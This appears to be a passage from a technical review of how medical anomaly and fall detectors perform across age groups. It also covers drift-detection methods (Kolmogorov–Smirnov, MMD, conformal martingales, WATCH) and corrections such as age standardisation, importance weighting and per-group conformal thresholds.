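Comparisons between younger and older adults are closer to the claim about "senior" and "young" patients, but most of them test the opposite direction, from young to old, because developers usually train on younger people. Fall detectors are the clearest example. Falling on purpose is dangerous for older people, so researchers ask young volunteers to do it. *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection* describes the usual test as a handful of young, healthy adults falling onto a pad.

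*SisFall*, a public dataset from 2017, contains recordings from waist-worn motion sensors for 23 adults aged 19 to 30 and 15 aged 60 to 75. Its developers tried five measures of movement. They used the young adults' data to set thresholds above which a movement counts as a fall, then applied those thresholds to the older group.

| Measure of movement | Falls detected: young | Falls detected: older | Ordinary activities flagged: young | Ordinary activities flagged: older |
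|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal acceleration | 94% | 77% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Range of acceleration | 99% | 84% | 19.5% | 3.6% |
| Variation in horizontal acceleration | 96% | 85% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Variation in total acceleration | 98% | 88% | 19.3% | 3.6% |
| Accumulated horizontal acceleration | 93% | 63% | 5.6% | 4.8% |

Every measure detected fewer of the older group's falls and raised fewer false alarms. This would be expected if older people move less forcefully, so that both their falls and their ordinary movements are less likely to reach the threshold. When the developers set new thresholds on the older group, all five were lower. Using those thresholds on young adults would probably have increased false alarms, but the developers did not test this.

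Changing the threshold recovered only part of the lost performance. For horizontal acceleration, the average of recall and the share of ordinary activities correctly accepted was 95.2% in young adults. In the older group, it was 87.5% with the young adults' threshold and 90.5% with a new one. The new threshold regained about 3 of the nearly 8 points lost, but the estimate varied by about 6 points between test runs.

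A serious weakness of the recall figures for older people is that all 75 falls came from one man, a 60-year-old judo expert who cushioned his landings. The lower false-alarm rate is based on more people, but the older group skipped several demanding activities, such as jumping and hurrying up and down stairs. The rate may therefore be lower partly because their test was easier.

Results on real falls are mixed. According to *SisFall*, *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) found a similar loss of recall on 29 falls of severely impaired patients with Parkinson's disease. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a later detector that was trained on laboratory falls and still detected 8 of 10 real falls by older adults, with between 0.05 and 0.15 false alarms an hour. Its developers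 had designed the laboratory falls to resemble the common ways older people fall, which may matter more than the age of the volunteers. With only ten real falls, however, the true recall could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

In *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested models that recognise everyday activities from wrist-sensor data. They tested them on 14 mostly younger adults, aged 16 to 52, and 13 older adults, aged 61 to 90. They trained each model in two ways, either on other members of the same group or on a separate dataset of 46 students. For the older adults, this allows a comparison between models trained on their own age group and models trained on students. The students' data included no lying down, so the averages below, which are for one of the models, cover only sitting, standing, walking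 and running.

| Training data | F1 score, younger adults | F1 score, older adults | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 83.5% | 68.3% | 15.3 points |
| Students | 76.0% | 57.5% | 18.5 points |

The gap between the younger and older groups was 18.5 points with the student-trained model and 15.3 points with the model trained on older adults. Training on students instead of older adults therefore widened the gap by only about 3 points. Researchers who tested only the student-trained model might have attributed all 18.5 points to the students' age.

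The 15 points reflect differences in data collection as well as age. The younger group performed set activities under supervision, while the older group wore the watch for a week of normal life, in which "walking" included shopping and walking the dog. Khayami and colleagues therefore do not claim to have isolated the effect of age. They also found that average movements differed no more between age groups than between datasets. The older adults stood out for greater variation in the force and rhythm of their walking, and adjusting a detector's average would not remove that difference.

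As in the dengue study, data from a wide range of ages helped. After training on the students, the simplest model had a gap of 32.4 points, while a model with one part pretrained on unlabelled recordings of UK Biobank participants aged 45 to 79 had a gap of 19.3 points.

### Early-warning scores

Hospitals use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to identify patients who are getting worse. It adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, heart rate, consciousness and temperature, and a total of 7 or more means high risk. Like an anomaly detector, it gives points for readings outside fixed normal ranges, which are the same for every adult. Its developers left out age because it barely improved the AUROC. *One Score Fits All?* criticizes them for not considering other measures, such as whether the predicted risks match the actual ones.

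The results by age are inconsistent.

- In a pooled analysis of patients with infections, *National Early Warning Score Does Not Accurately Predict Mortality*, the AUROC of NEWS was 0.63 at age 70 or over and 0.72 in younger patients.
- Among emergency patients aged 80 or older, the AUROC of NEWS and three similar scores fell with age, most steeply after 90, while a fifth score improved, according to *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*.
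- In *Predicting severe outcomes using national early warning score (NEWS)*, which covers patients already seen by a hospital's rapid response system, the AUROC for death in hospital was 0.666 below age 80 and 0.648 above, with no significant difference.
- Among patients with COVID-19 in Poland, the AUROC of NEWS2, an updated version, was 0.77 below age 65 and 0.68 from 65 on, according to *Predicting Mortality for COVID-19 Patients Admitted to an Emergency Department*.

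None of these comparisons includes a second score fitted to the older patients, so they cannot show whether NEWS scores older people's vital signs incorrectly or whether their deaths are harder to predict. In *Exploring the impact of age on the predictive power*, adding age to NEWS2 raised the AUROC for death within 30 days from 0.66 to 0.70 but did not significantly improve it for death within 24 hours. Age may therefore be more useful as a sign of general frailty than as a guide to interpreting a patient's current vital signs.

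An unsuitable threshold can cause errors even when a score ranks patients well. In another COVID-19 study, *Predictive Value of 5 Early Warning Scores for Critical COVID-19 Patients*, NEWS2 ranked patients about equally well in both age groups, with an AUROC of 0.829 for those aged 65 and over and 0.803 for younger patients. However, the best threshold was 8 for the older group and 10 for the younger one. A hospital that applied the older group's threshold to everyone would therefore also flag younger patients with scores of 8 and 9, most of them probably needlessly.

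That is a move from older to younger adults, as in the claim about risk profilers. *Early warning score adjusted for age* makes a similar argument about whole scores. Most hospital patients are over 45, so scores developed on all of them may work less well for younger patients. The paper presents an age-specific score based on the statistical distributions of vital signs, much as an anomaly detector defines normal readings.

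### What carries over to anomaly detectors

The sizes of these losses do not carry over from supervised classifiers to anomaly detectors. A classifier can learn to give no weight to heart rate if it does not help identify a disease, so a child's faster heart rate need not affect the result. A kNN detector that measures distance to normal readings includes heart rate whether or not it is useful, so the same child may look abnormal. In this respect, an anomaly detector could be more sensitive to age than the classifiers in these studies.

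In another respect, the detector could be less sensitive to age. Much of the loss in performance in children came from differences in the disease, such as smaller lung nodules or a different kind of seizure. False glucose readings don't have these differences, because an attacker could send the same value to a patient of any age. The detector would still have to distinguish that value from the patient's own normal readings, which age does affect.

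The most relevant results therefore come from healthy people and ordinary activities. Models trained on adults raised more false alarms on healthy younger children, while fall detectors tuned to young adults raised fewer false alarms on older adults. Both results fit the expectation that error rates change when a fixed threshold is applied to a group with different normal measurements. Meissen and colleagues varied the ages in the training data of unsupervised detectors for chest X-rays and found a moderate effect in the same direction.

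None of these studies includes an attacker, and neither glucose paper by Elnawawy and colleagues breaks down its results by age. The evidence described here therefore doesn't show what recall a detector trained on older patients achieves when a younger patient is attacked. To measure this, researchers would need to train one detector on each age group, using the same sensors and simulated attack, and test both detectors on both groups. They would need to report AUROC as well as recall and the false-alarm rate at the original threshold, because a developer needs far less data to correct a misplaced threshold than to fix a detector that ranks attacks poorly against normal readings.

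## Detecting that the patients have changed

An anomaly detector checks single readings or short stretches of them, while a drift test checks whether the stream as a whole has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) draws this distinction for one family of methods. A detector trained on older adults registers a child's heart rate of 95 as one odd reading, but only a run of such readings suggests that the ward now treats different patients.

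### A change that hides in the average

In the invented heart-rate example, the detector trained on older adults flags 5% of their normal readings and 67% of children's. Suppose the ward starts to admit children, who soon supply 5% of all readings. The overall alarm rate becomes

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 67% ≈ 8%

Staff who used to get 50 alarms per 1,000 readings now get about 81, an increase they could mistake for normal weekly variation. But the false-alarm rate among the children is 67% from the start.

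The average heart rate changes even less noticeably. It rises by 5% of the 25-beat difference between the groups, or 1.25 beats per minute. A test that has a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting this rise needs

n = ((1.96 × 10 + 0.84 × 11.5) / 1.25)² ≈ 550

independent readings. Here 10 is the standard deviation before the change and 11.5 the standard deviation of the mixed readings afterwards.

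If the hospital counts children's alarms separately, it needs about four readings, each from a different child, to detect the change. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag two or more of the four 1.4% of the time. At a rate of 67%, it would flag that many about 90% of the time. The hospital must therefore monitor alarms by age, in bands narrow enough to separate infants from teenagers.

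The calculation requires independent readings, and many readings from one patient are not independent. Suppose the older adults' personal averages vary with a standard deviation of 8, and each person's readings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6. Together these give the overall standard deviation of 10, since 8² + 6² = 10². Two readings from the same person then have a correlation of 64/100, or 0.64, and m readings from one person carry as much information about the group's average as

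m / (1 + (m − 1) × 0.64)

independent readings. A full day of 288 readings is worth about 1.6, and a month is worth hardly more. The hospital would therefore need about 350 patients to detect the rise in the average, although a single patient produces 550 readings in less than two days. Consecutive readings also resemble each other, which reduces their value further.

Software that treats readings from the same patient as independent will raise frequent false alarms. Suppose it compares the average of one day's 2,880 readings from ten older adults with the expected 70. It will report a change about 89% of the time, even if the population has not changed, because ten people rarely average exactly 70. It is better to calculate one number per patient, such as the share of readings flagged that day, and compare patients.

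Comparing each patient with their own past can also help. *Unsupervised Detection of Behavioural Drifts with Dynamic Clustering and Trajectory Analysis* (Prenkaj and Velardi, 2023) gives the example of someone who always sleeps badly. Frequent waking is normal for that person, so the change to look for might be a gradual increase in time spent in bed.

### Comparing old readings with new ones

Most drift tests that work without labels compare a window of recent readings with a reference window of older ones. They vary in how they measure the difference.

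**The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares, for every value x, the share of readings below x in each window. Its statistic is the largest gap:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

In the heart-rate example, about 89% of older adults' readings are below 82 beats per minute, compared with 14% of children's, so D is about 0.75 if children replace all the older adults. If children supply 5% of the readings, D is only about 0.037. Random variation alone often produces a gap that large when the recent window holds fewer than about 1,300 independent readings, even if the reference window is very large.

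The test checks each signal separately, so it misses a change in how two signals relate if each has the same distribution as before. For example, it can miss that heart rate and breathing rate no longer rise together.

A reference window that moves with the data can hide a lasting change in the patients. The survey by Hinder and colleagues describes a streaming version in which readings that leave the recent window enter the reference window, which drops its oldest readings. If a ward switches from older adults to children, this version can raise an alarm during the switch. Once both windows contain only children's readings, it finds no difference, although the anomaly detector is still wrong about the children. A fixed reference window of readings from the training patients avoids this problem.

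**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) can compare several signals at once. Like the one-class SVM, it measures similarity with a kernel k, and it is usually calculated in squared form:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both windows come from the same distribution, readings from different windows resemble each other about as much as readings from the same window, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the readings between the windows and recalculates MMD. MMD can detect a change in how signals relate to each other, but a poorly chosen kernel makes it insensitive. Ordinary shuffling also assumes that the readings are independent.

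**The Jensen–Shannon divergence** divides the readings into bins and compares the share in each:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the old and new shares. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the windows have no bins in common. It measures the size of a change but does not provide a threshold for raising an alarm. It also depends on the number of bins and readings, and small samples can differ by chance. For continuous measurements, Brosten used the Wasserstein distance instead, which also reflects how far the values have moved.

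**A classifier** can also test for drift. The developer trains a model to tell reference readings from recent ones, then tests it on readings it has not seen. If the model does clearly better than chance, the two sets differ. If the reference readings came from older adults and the recent ones from children, heart rate alone would give an AUROC of about 0.94. If only 5% of the recent readings came from children, the AUROC would fall to about 0.52, barely better than guessing. The method also misses changes that its model cannot represent. For instance, a logistic regression on heart rate cannot detect that readings have become more spread out around the same average.

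None of these tests measures how much a difference in the inputs harms the detector's performance. The detector's errors may stay the same after a large difference or increase substantially after a small one.

### Monitors that need the right answers

If someone knows which decisions were wrong, software can track the error rate. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) calculates the share p of wrong decisions among the n made so far, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when the current p + s exceeds the stored p by more than three times the stored s.

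Suppose the error rate was 5% over the first 1,000 labelled readings, so s is about 0.7 percentage points. The alarm threshold is then about 7.1%. If the error rate rises to 8%, as it does when children supply 5% of the readings, DDM needs roughly 900 more labelled readings to reach the threshold, because p still includes the old decisions.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a more flexible method, keeps a window of recent results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. It tries every way of splitting the window into an earlier and a later part, and signals a change if the averages of the two parts differ too much. The split with the largest difference gives an estimate of when the change happened. ADWIN accepts any numbers between 0 and 1, so a hospital without labels could apply it to the anomaly detector's alarms. It would then detect a change in the alarm rate but not whether the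 alarms were right.

Labels are hard to get for an anomaly detector because no one normally knows whether a glucose reading is genuine. A hospital could check a sample of readings with finger-prick tests to estimate the false-alarm rate. Recall is harder to measure because most patients are not under attack, and the hospital may have no real attacks to count. It would then have to add simulated attacks to copies of recent readings and check how many the detector catches.

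### Betting against "no change"

A hospital that tests for a change in its patients every day, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, will soon get one. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by accumulating evidence over time. They place imaginary bets that the stream of patient data has changed, and the winnings measure the evidence. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a version called the Simple Jumper. With a large reference set of older adults' heart rates, it works as follows.

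1. Score how unusual the new reading is, for example by its distance from the older adults' average.
2. Calculate p, the share of readings that are at least as unusual. For a heart rate of 95, p is about 0.01. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Start with a capital of 1, divided equally among three pots. One bets on small values of p, one on large values, and one does not bet.
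4. Before each new reading, take 1% from every pot and share it equally among the three, so that no pot stays empty.
5. Multiply each pot by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 for the pot that bets on small values, 1 for the pot that bets on large values and 0 for the pot that does not bet.
6. Add up the pots, and raise an alarm if the total reaches 100.

At p = 0.01, the pot betting on small p-values grows by 49% and the pot betting on large p-values shrinks by 49%, so the total is still 1 after one reading. A second reading of 95 raises the total to about 1.16, and after fifteen such readings it passes 100.

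If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, so the probability that the total reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts.

The method works much worse if only 5% of the readings come from children. The pot bet on small values grows with most of the children's readings but shrinks on average with the older adults'. Overall, it typically shrinks by 2% to 3% per reading, so the alarm may come very late.

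The guarantee also requires the readings to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same readings is equally likely. A patient's heart rates are not exchangeable, because a reading of 90 is more likely to follow one of 88 than one of 60. Applying the method to one value per patient would come closer to meeting this condition.

Vovk and colleagues tested the method on wines in random order. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red ones. At a threshold of 100, the median delay before an alarm ranged from 55 to 720 wines for scores based on prediction errors. The median delay was 29 wines for a score that used only the distance to the nearest training wine, much like kNN. This score requires no labels, but it also reacts to unfamiliar inputs that are harmless.

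During long periods without change, the capital slowly shrinks and must recover before an alarm is possible. A variant called CUSUM reacts faster after such periods because it compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value, but it guarantees only a minimum average time before a false alarm. With a threshold of 10,000, that minimum is 10,000 readings, which a ward of 20 patients produces in less than two days.

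### Is the change harmful?

A useful monitor would ignore harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between harmless and harmful changes with an invented model that predicts sepsis from a patient's age. A mild shift towards young adults is harmless, because the training data include many of them and their risk is low and easy to predict. A shift to people much older than the training patients is harmful. The arrival of a new microbe that makes children especially ill is also harmful, even if the mix of ages stays the same.

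WATCH runs two martingales, one that monitors only the inputs and one that also uses the correct answers. When the input monitor detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to stored examples that resemble the new patients.

| Input monitor | Main monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | Mild shift that the method can adapt to |
| Change | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar to adapt to |
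| No change | Alarm | The relation between inputs and answers has changed |

On medical spending data, a standard martingale raised an alarm even though the prediction intervals still contained the right answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. WATCH adapted without raising an alarm. After harmful changes in the same dataset, WATCH raised an alarm after an average of 116 examples, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracks errors directly. However, WATCH's main monitor needs labels, which a detector of manipulated readings usually lacks.

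Other methods try to replace some or all of the labels:

- Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first one's errors, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026).
- *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) builds on research that tracks disagreement between models. If models that fit the training data equally well disagree much more about new patients, at least some of them must be making more errors.
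- Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine labels guessed by a model with a small number of true ones. The true labels correct for the model's mistakes, so the limit on false alarms holds even if its guesses are poor.

The methods that use no true labels depend on assumptions that may not hold for a new age group. A model trained on older adults to estimate the detector's errors might be as wrong about children as the detector is. Several models trained on older adults could also all wrongly flag a child's heart rate of 95 as manipulated. The approach of Zhang and colleagues is therefore the safest of the three for a hospital that can check some readings by hand.

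### Three monitors on one glucose model

Leung and colleagues built a model that predicts low glucose up to an hour ahead, and tested how well different methods of monitoring the model reveal a problem in it. The data came from 225 adults in a trial, aged 44 on average, who wore a glucose sensor for about six months. They calculated 29 features from the readings, such as the current glucose and how fast it was changing. They then trained a model based on decision trees on 75% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

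The model had an AUROC of 0.946. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall was 89.6% and its false-alarm rate was 15.5%. Low glucose followed only 4.68% of the readings, so about 22% of the warnings were right.

The researchers then selected or altered test data to imitate changes in patients' behaviour and in the sensor. They monitored the average Jensen–Shannon divergence of the features, several measures of performance, and how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Some of the changes would have misled anyone who monitored only one of the three.

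| Change | Average divergence | Effect on the model | What would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose mostly high | 0.009 | Recall fell, although the AUROC rose | Divergence and AUROC |
| Glucose highly variable | 0.042 | Recall rose | Divergence |
| Sensor in use 10–20% of the time | 0.053 | Little change | Divergence |
| Sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high | 0.020 | Recall fell sharply, AUROC barely changed | AUROC |

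The patients with mostly high glucose are the most worrying case. Their inputs differed least from the training data, and the model ranked risky and safe moments better than before, but it missed more episodes of low glucose at the fixed threshold.

Feature importance helped explain some of these results. When patients used the sensor less, the model still relied mainly on the current reading and its rate of change, which do not require a full week of data. But random errors of just 5% in the readings made glucose appear to fall suddenly, so the model predicted low glucose too often.

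Divergence depends partly on sample size, so groups of different sizes are hard to compare directly. The divergence was highest, at 0.109, for patients with mostly low glucose, who made up only 2.5% of the test data. Leung and colleagues therefore also compared each group's divergence with those of 1,000 random training samples of the same size. By that measure, patients with mostly low glucose had changed less than patients with steady glucose in the low-risk range, whose raw divergence was only 0.015.

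Combining the three monitors is sensible, but it would be harder outside the experiment. Leung and colleagues knew the true glucose values because they had altered the readings. In practice, a sensor that reads 20 mg/dL too high would also supply the labels. A true glucose of 60 would appear as 80, and the performance monitor would not count it as a missed episode. The researchers acknowledge that real changes may also occur together and that their sensor was an older type. They did not test a change of age group.

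### Changes that common tests cannot detect

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that many common tests that compare two time windows miss some changes however much data a hospital collects. These tests compare what each window contains on average, so they miss changes that cancel out within the windows. The problem comes from the choice of windows, so a better measure of difference does not solve it. Combining tests with different windows misses fewer changes, and tests that analyse a whole period at once do not have this particular weakness.

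The same property can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes between day and night and at weekends. Their test reacted to weekends when the windows were one day long, but mainly to the leak when they were one week long. Heart rate also follows a daily rhythm, so windows that cover whole days should keep the test from raising an alarm every night.

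A test can also miss a change that happened before monitoring began, as when a children's ward installs a detector trained on older adults. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) reports that many conformal martingales failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the start. Vovk and colleagues avoided this in the wine experiment by running each martingale on white wines first. A hospital could likewise run the test first on stored readings from the training patients, if the developer supplies them.

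### A new kind of patient or an attack?

Suppose the alarm rate on the older adults' ward rises from 5% to 8%. The cause may be that children now supply 5% of the readings, or that an attacker is raising about 4% of the older adults' readings to around 100 beats per minute. Either change would raise the average heart rate by a little over one beat per minute and add a similar cluster of high readings, centred on 95 for the children and 100 for the attack. A drift test that receives only heart rates could detect either change but would have great difficulty telling them apart.

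More data of the same kind would help only because these two clusters differ slightly. An attacker could remove that difference by choosing false readings centred on 95, with the same spread as the children's. Telling the false readings from the children's would then require information about where the readings came from.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the same shift can come from a change in the population or from an error in the system that prepares the data, and that estimating its effect requires knowing which. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating the two sources separately generally improved estimates of the model's performance and of how much a repair would help. They did not study attackers, who can deliberately imitate a change in the population.

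A hospital has information that a drift test lacks. Admission records show whether the flagged readings come from children. Other signals, such as breathing rate, may also help. Children usually have faster heart and breathing rates than adults, but an attacker who alters only the heart rate leaves the breathing rate unchanged. Device logs may show that a reading changed after it left the sensor, or that the ward received new sensors on the day the alarms began.

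The most direct check is to repeat the measurement without using the same connection, because an attacker who controls that connection could falsify the second reading too. A nurse can count the pulse to check heart rate, or do a finger-prick test with a separate meter to check glucose. If the attack explains the rise, about 41% of the flagged readings are false, and staff who recheck ten randomly chosen flagged readings soon after they arrive have about a 0.5% chance of finding all ten genuine. Staff should make this check before anyone uses the new readings to update the detector.

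## Correcting a detector for another age group

If staff find that the flagged readings are genuine and come from younger patients, the hospital has to correct the detector. Some corrections need no readings from the new patients, while others need days or weeks of readings from each one. A simpler alternative is to train one pooled detector on patients of all ages. In the heart-rate example, the pooled detector raised few false alarms but missed about 95% of the attacks, because it accepted any reading that was normal at some age, regardless of the patient's own age.

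### Age-standardised inputs

Software can apply the age charts that doctors use before a reading reaches the detector. It replaces the reading x with its distance from the norm:

z = (x − μ(age)) / σ(age)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation at the patient's age. A heart rate of 95 beats per minute has a z-value of 0 for a child and 2.5 for an older adult. The detector learns from the older adults' z-values and accepts anything between −1.96 and 1.96. That range is 50.4 to 89.6 beats per minute for an older adult and 71.5 to 118.5 for a child.

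| | Pooled detector | Age-standardised detector |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults' normal readings flagged | 2.5% | 5% |
| Children's normal readings flagged | 2.5% | 5% |
| Older adults' readings raised to around 100, missed | 97% | 15% |
| Children's readings lowered to around 70, missed | 95% | 45% |

The detector achieves this with no children in its training data, but it still misses more attacks on children than on older adults. This is partly because the attacker changes children's readings by 25 beats and older adults' by 30. Even with a 25-beat change in both groups, the detector would miss 29% of the attacks on older adults and 45% of those on children. Children's heart rates vary more, so the same change is less unusual for them.

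The method assumes that age changes only the average and spread of the readings. If the readings at some age are skewed, software can convert them to centiles instead. Neither version corrects for age differences in how readings rise and fall during the day or in how two signals move together.

Any error in the chart also carries over to a standardised detector. Published median heart rates for infants differ by 9 to 16 beats per minute. If infants' heart rates have a standard deviation of about 15 beats per minute, a chart whose median is wrong by 9 to 16 beats raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to between 9% and 19%.

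An age chart would explain little of the variation in glucose among people with type 1 diabetes. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* (Zghal, Cremona and colleagues, 2026) describes 84 insulin-pump users aged 12 to 17 and 380 adult users. On average, glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 26.9% of the time in the young people and 22.2% in the adults. Individual figures ranged from under 1% to 68% in the young people and from under 1% to 92% in the adults. Two patients in the same age group can therefore differ far more than the two groups' averages do.

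Standardisation also has to adjust the property that differs between the age groups. This is probably why matching image contrast did not remove the false alarms that Erdman and colleagues found on children's X-rays.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps the older adults' readings as training data but gives more weight to those that resemble children's. The weight is a density ratio,

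w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where p is the height of the children's curve at x and q is the height of the older adults' curve. At 70 beats per minute the weight is about 0.1. At 95 it is 0.0332 / 0.00175, or about 19, and at 110 it is 0.0152 / 0.0000134, or about 1,140.

The method requires overlap, meaning that every reading that can occur in children can also occur in older adults. The example meets this condition in theory, because bell curves never quite reach zero, but a real sample does not. Among 10,000 readings from older adults, the highest is usually about 108. Roughly one in seven of the children's readings is higher than that, and weighting cannot account for them because the sample has no readings in that range to weight.

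The effective sample size measures how much information remains after weighting:

(Σw)² / Σw²

Three readings with equal weights have an effective sample size of 3. If the weights are 19, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 19.2² / 361.02, or about 1.02, because one reading dominates. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, divide this number by the number of readings and show that, as the sample grows, the resulting share approaches 1/E[w²], where E is the average over the old population. For two bell curves, with μ and σ as before,

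E[w²] = σ_q² / (σ_p √(2σ_q² − σ_p²)) × exp((μ_p − μ_q)² / (2σ_q² − σ_p²))

With the heart rates from the example, this is

100 / (12 × √56) × exp(625 / 56) ≈ 1.114 × 70,300 ≈ 78,300

By this measure, about 78,000 readings from older adults carry as much information as one reading from a child. At one reading every five minutes, that is nine months of monitoring. If the children's standard deviation were above about 14.1, the average would be infinite.

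The sample formula can overstate the effective sample size. For 10,000 readings from older adults, it typically gives a value on the order of 100, while the long-run share implies about 0.13, because the sample lacks the extreme readings that would have the largest weights.

Weighting is much more useful when the groups are close. If two bell curves have the same spread and their means are d standard deviations apart, the mean squared weight, E[w²], is exp(d²). Matching one reading from the new group therefore takes about 1.3 readings from the original group when the means are half a standard deviation apart, 2.7 at one and 55 at two. A move from older to younger adults could be manageable even though a move to children is not.

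More inputs make the correction harder. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a signal can never raise the long-run effective share. A window of 12 time steps and four signals, as in the 2025 glucose experiments, contains 48 values. If each value differed by half a standard deviation between age groups and all were independent, it would take exp(12), or about 163,000, old readings to match one new one. The true number would probably be lower because readings in a window resemble each other. Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of inputs first, but this may remove a signal that a detector of manipulated readings needs.

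The standard method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that a given reading has the same correct label in both groups. A heart rate of 100 breaks that assumption because it is probably false in an older adult and probably genuine in a child. With this method, a classifier trained on labelled readings would give extra weight to the wrong label.

A detector trained only on normal readings avoids the label problem but gains little from weighting, because the hospital needs normal readings from children to estimate p and could train the detector on those directly. Weighting helps mainly when p comes from a published chart, or when the hospital has few readings from children and the age gap is small.

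### A threshold for each age group

A hospital can also leave the detector as it is and give each age group its own threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold for children from normal pediatric cases that the detector did not train on. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) works out the method's properties for outlier detectors.

1. Take one genuine reading from each of n children and calculate the detector's score for it.
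2. For a new reading, count how many of the n scores are at least as high.
3. Calculate p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1).
4. Flag the reading if p is 5% or less.

With readings from 19 children, the smallest possible p is 1/20, so the detector flags a new reading only if it scores higher than all 19. With 18 children, the smallest p is 5.3%, which is above the 5% cutoff, so the detector could never flag anything. A normal reading from a twentieth child is no more likely than the other 19 to score highest, so the detector wrongly flags one in 20 such readings. The 19 readings must come from different children, because readings from one child mostly show what is normal for that child.

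The 5% is an average over all the groups of children that the hospital might have happened to recruit. For one particular group, the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is 5% of n + 1, rounded down. When no rounding is necessary, its standard deviation is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / (n + 2))

This is 4.8 percentage points for 19 children and 1.5 for 199. The chance that the hospital's actual false-alarm rate is above 10% is 14% with 19 children and below 1% with 199.

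A hospital that wants more certainty can use a larger group of 45 children and flag only readings that score higher than all of theirs. It can then be 90% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. The average false-alarm rate falls to about 2%, but the detector catches fewer attacks.

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) illustrates the tradeoff between assurance and timely confirmation in a system that checks surgical videos for a standard safety view. With group-wise conformal thresholds, 19% to 32% of repeated calibrations exceeded at least one error limit. A stricter rule gave more assurance about the individual system, but in one test it confirmed 6 of 62 adequate videos in time, compared with 11 under the group-wise thresholds.

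#### Why recall does not recover

The guarantee covers only normal readings. If the detector scores each heart rate by its distance from the older adults' 70 beats per minute, the children's threshold has to rise from 19.6 beats per minute to 44.7. For children, this has the same effect as loosening the threshold for everyone. The detector misses almost all attacks that lower their heart rates to around 70, though it catches 80% of those that raise them by 30 beats per minute.

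No other threshold would solve this, because the detector ranks the readings wrongly. A child's normal readings are far from 70 and readings lowered by an attack are close to it, so the detector gives the normal readings higher scores. Its AUROC for these attacks is about 0.13, far worse than guessing. Standardising by age before calibrating would correct both the ranking and the false-alarm rate.

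Separate thresholds still have one clear advantage over loosening a single threshold for everyone. The threshold for older adults stays the same, so the detector still catches 85% of attacks that raise their readings.

The same calibration could replace the median thresholds in *ROAST*, which flag about half of the normal readings when the training data are all normal. Recall would probably fall, since the recall figures that Elnawawy and colleagues report depend on those thresholds. The calibration patients should represent everyone who will use the detector, including patients the risk profiler left out of the training data. If calibration used only the "less vulnerable" patients, the 5% would not apply to patients whose glucose is less steady.

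Undetected attacks in the calibration data can shift the threshold in either direction. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that outliers in this data usually make the detector raise fewer false alarms than intended and miss more true outliers. This happens when the outliers score higher than normal cases. The lowered heart rates in the example score lower than normal cases, so they would make the threshold too low and increase the children's false alarms.

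#### Small groups

Two studies with separate thresholds had different results. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) compares pooled and separate calibration of anomaly scores in six groups of particle-physics events. The average p-value for normal events should be 0.5. Pooled calibration gave averages from 0.33 to 0.66 across the groups, while separate calibration gave 0.5 in all six.

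The benefit is less certain with few patients. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted how markers of Alzheimer's disease would develop in individual patients, and gave each prediction a band meant to contain the true values 90% or 95% of the time. A true value outside its band corresponds to a false alarm. For patients aged 80 and over, one of their two models gave these results.

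| Dataset and target | Band calibrated on all ages | Band calibrated on the age group | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 90% | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| ADNI, 95% | 97.1% | 92.2% | 96.1% |
| OASIS-3, 90% | 84.8% | 83.4% | 91.7% |
| OASIS-3, 95% | 93.8% | 84.1% | 96.6% |

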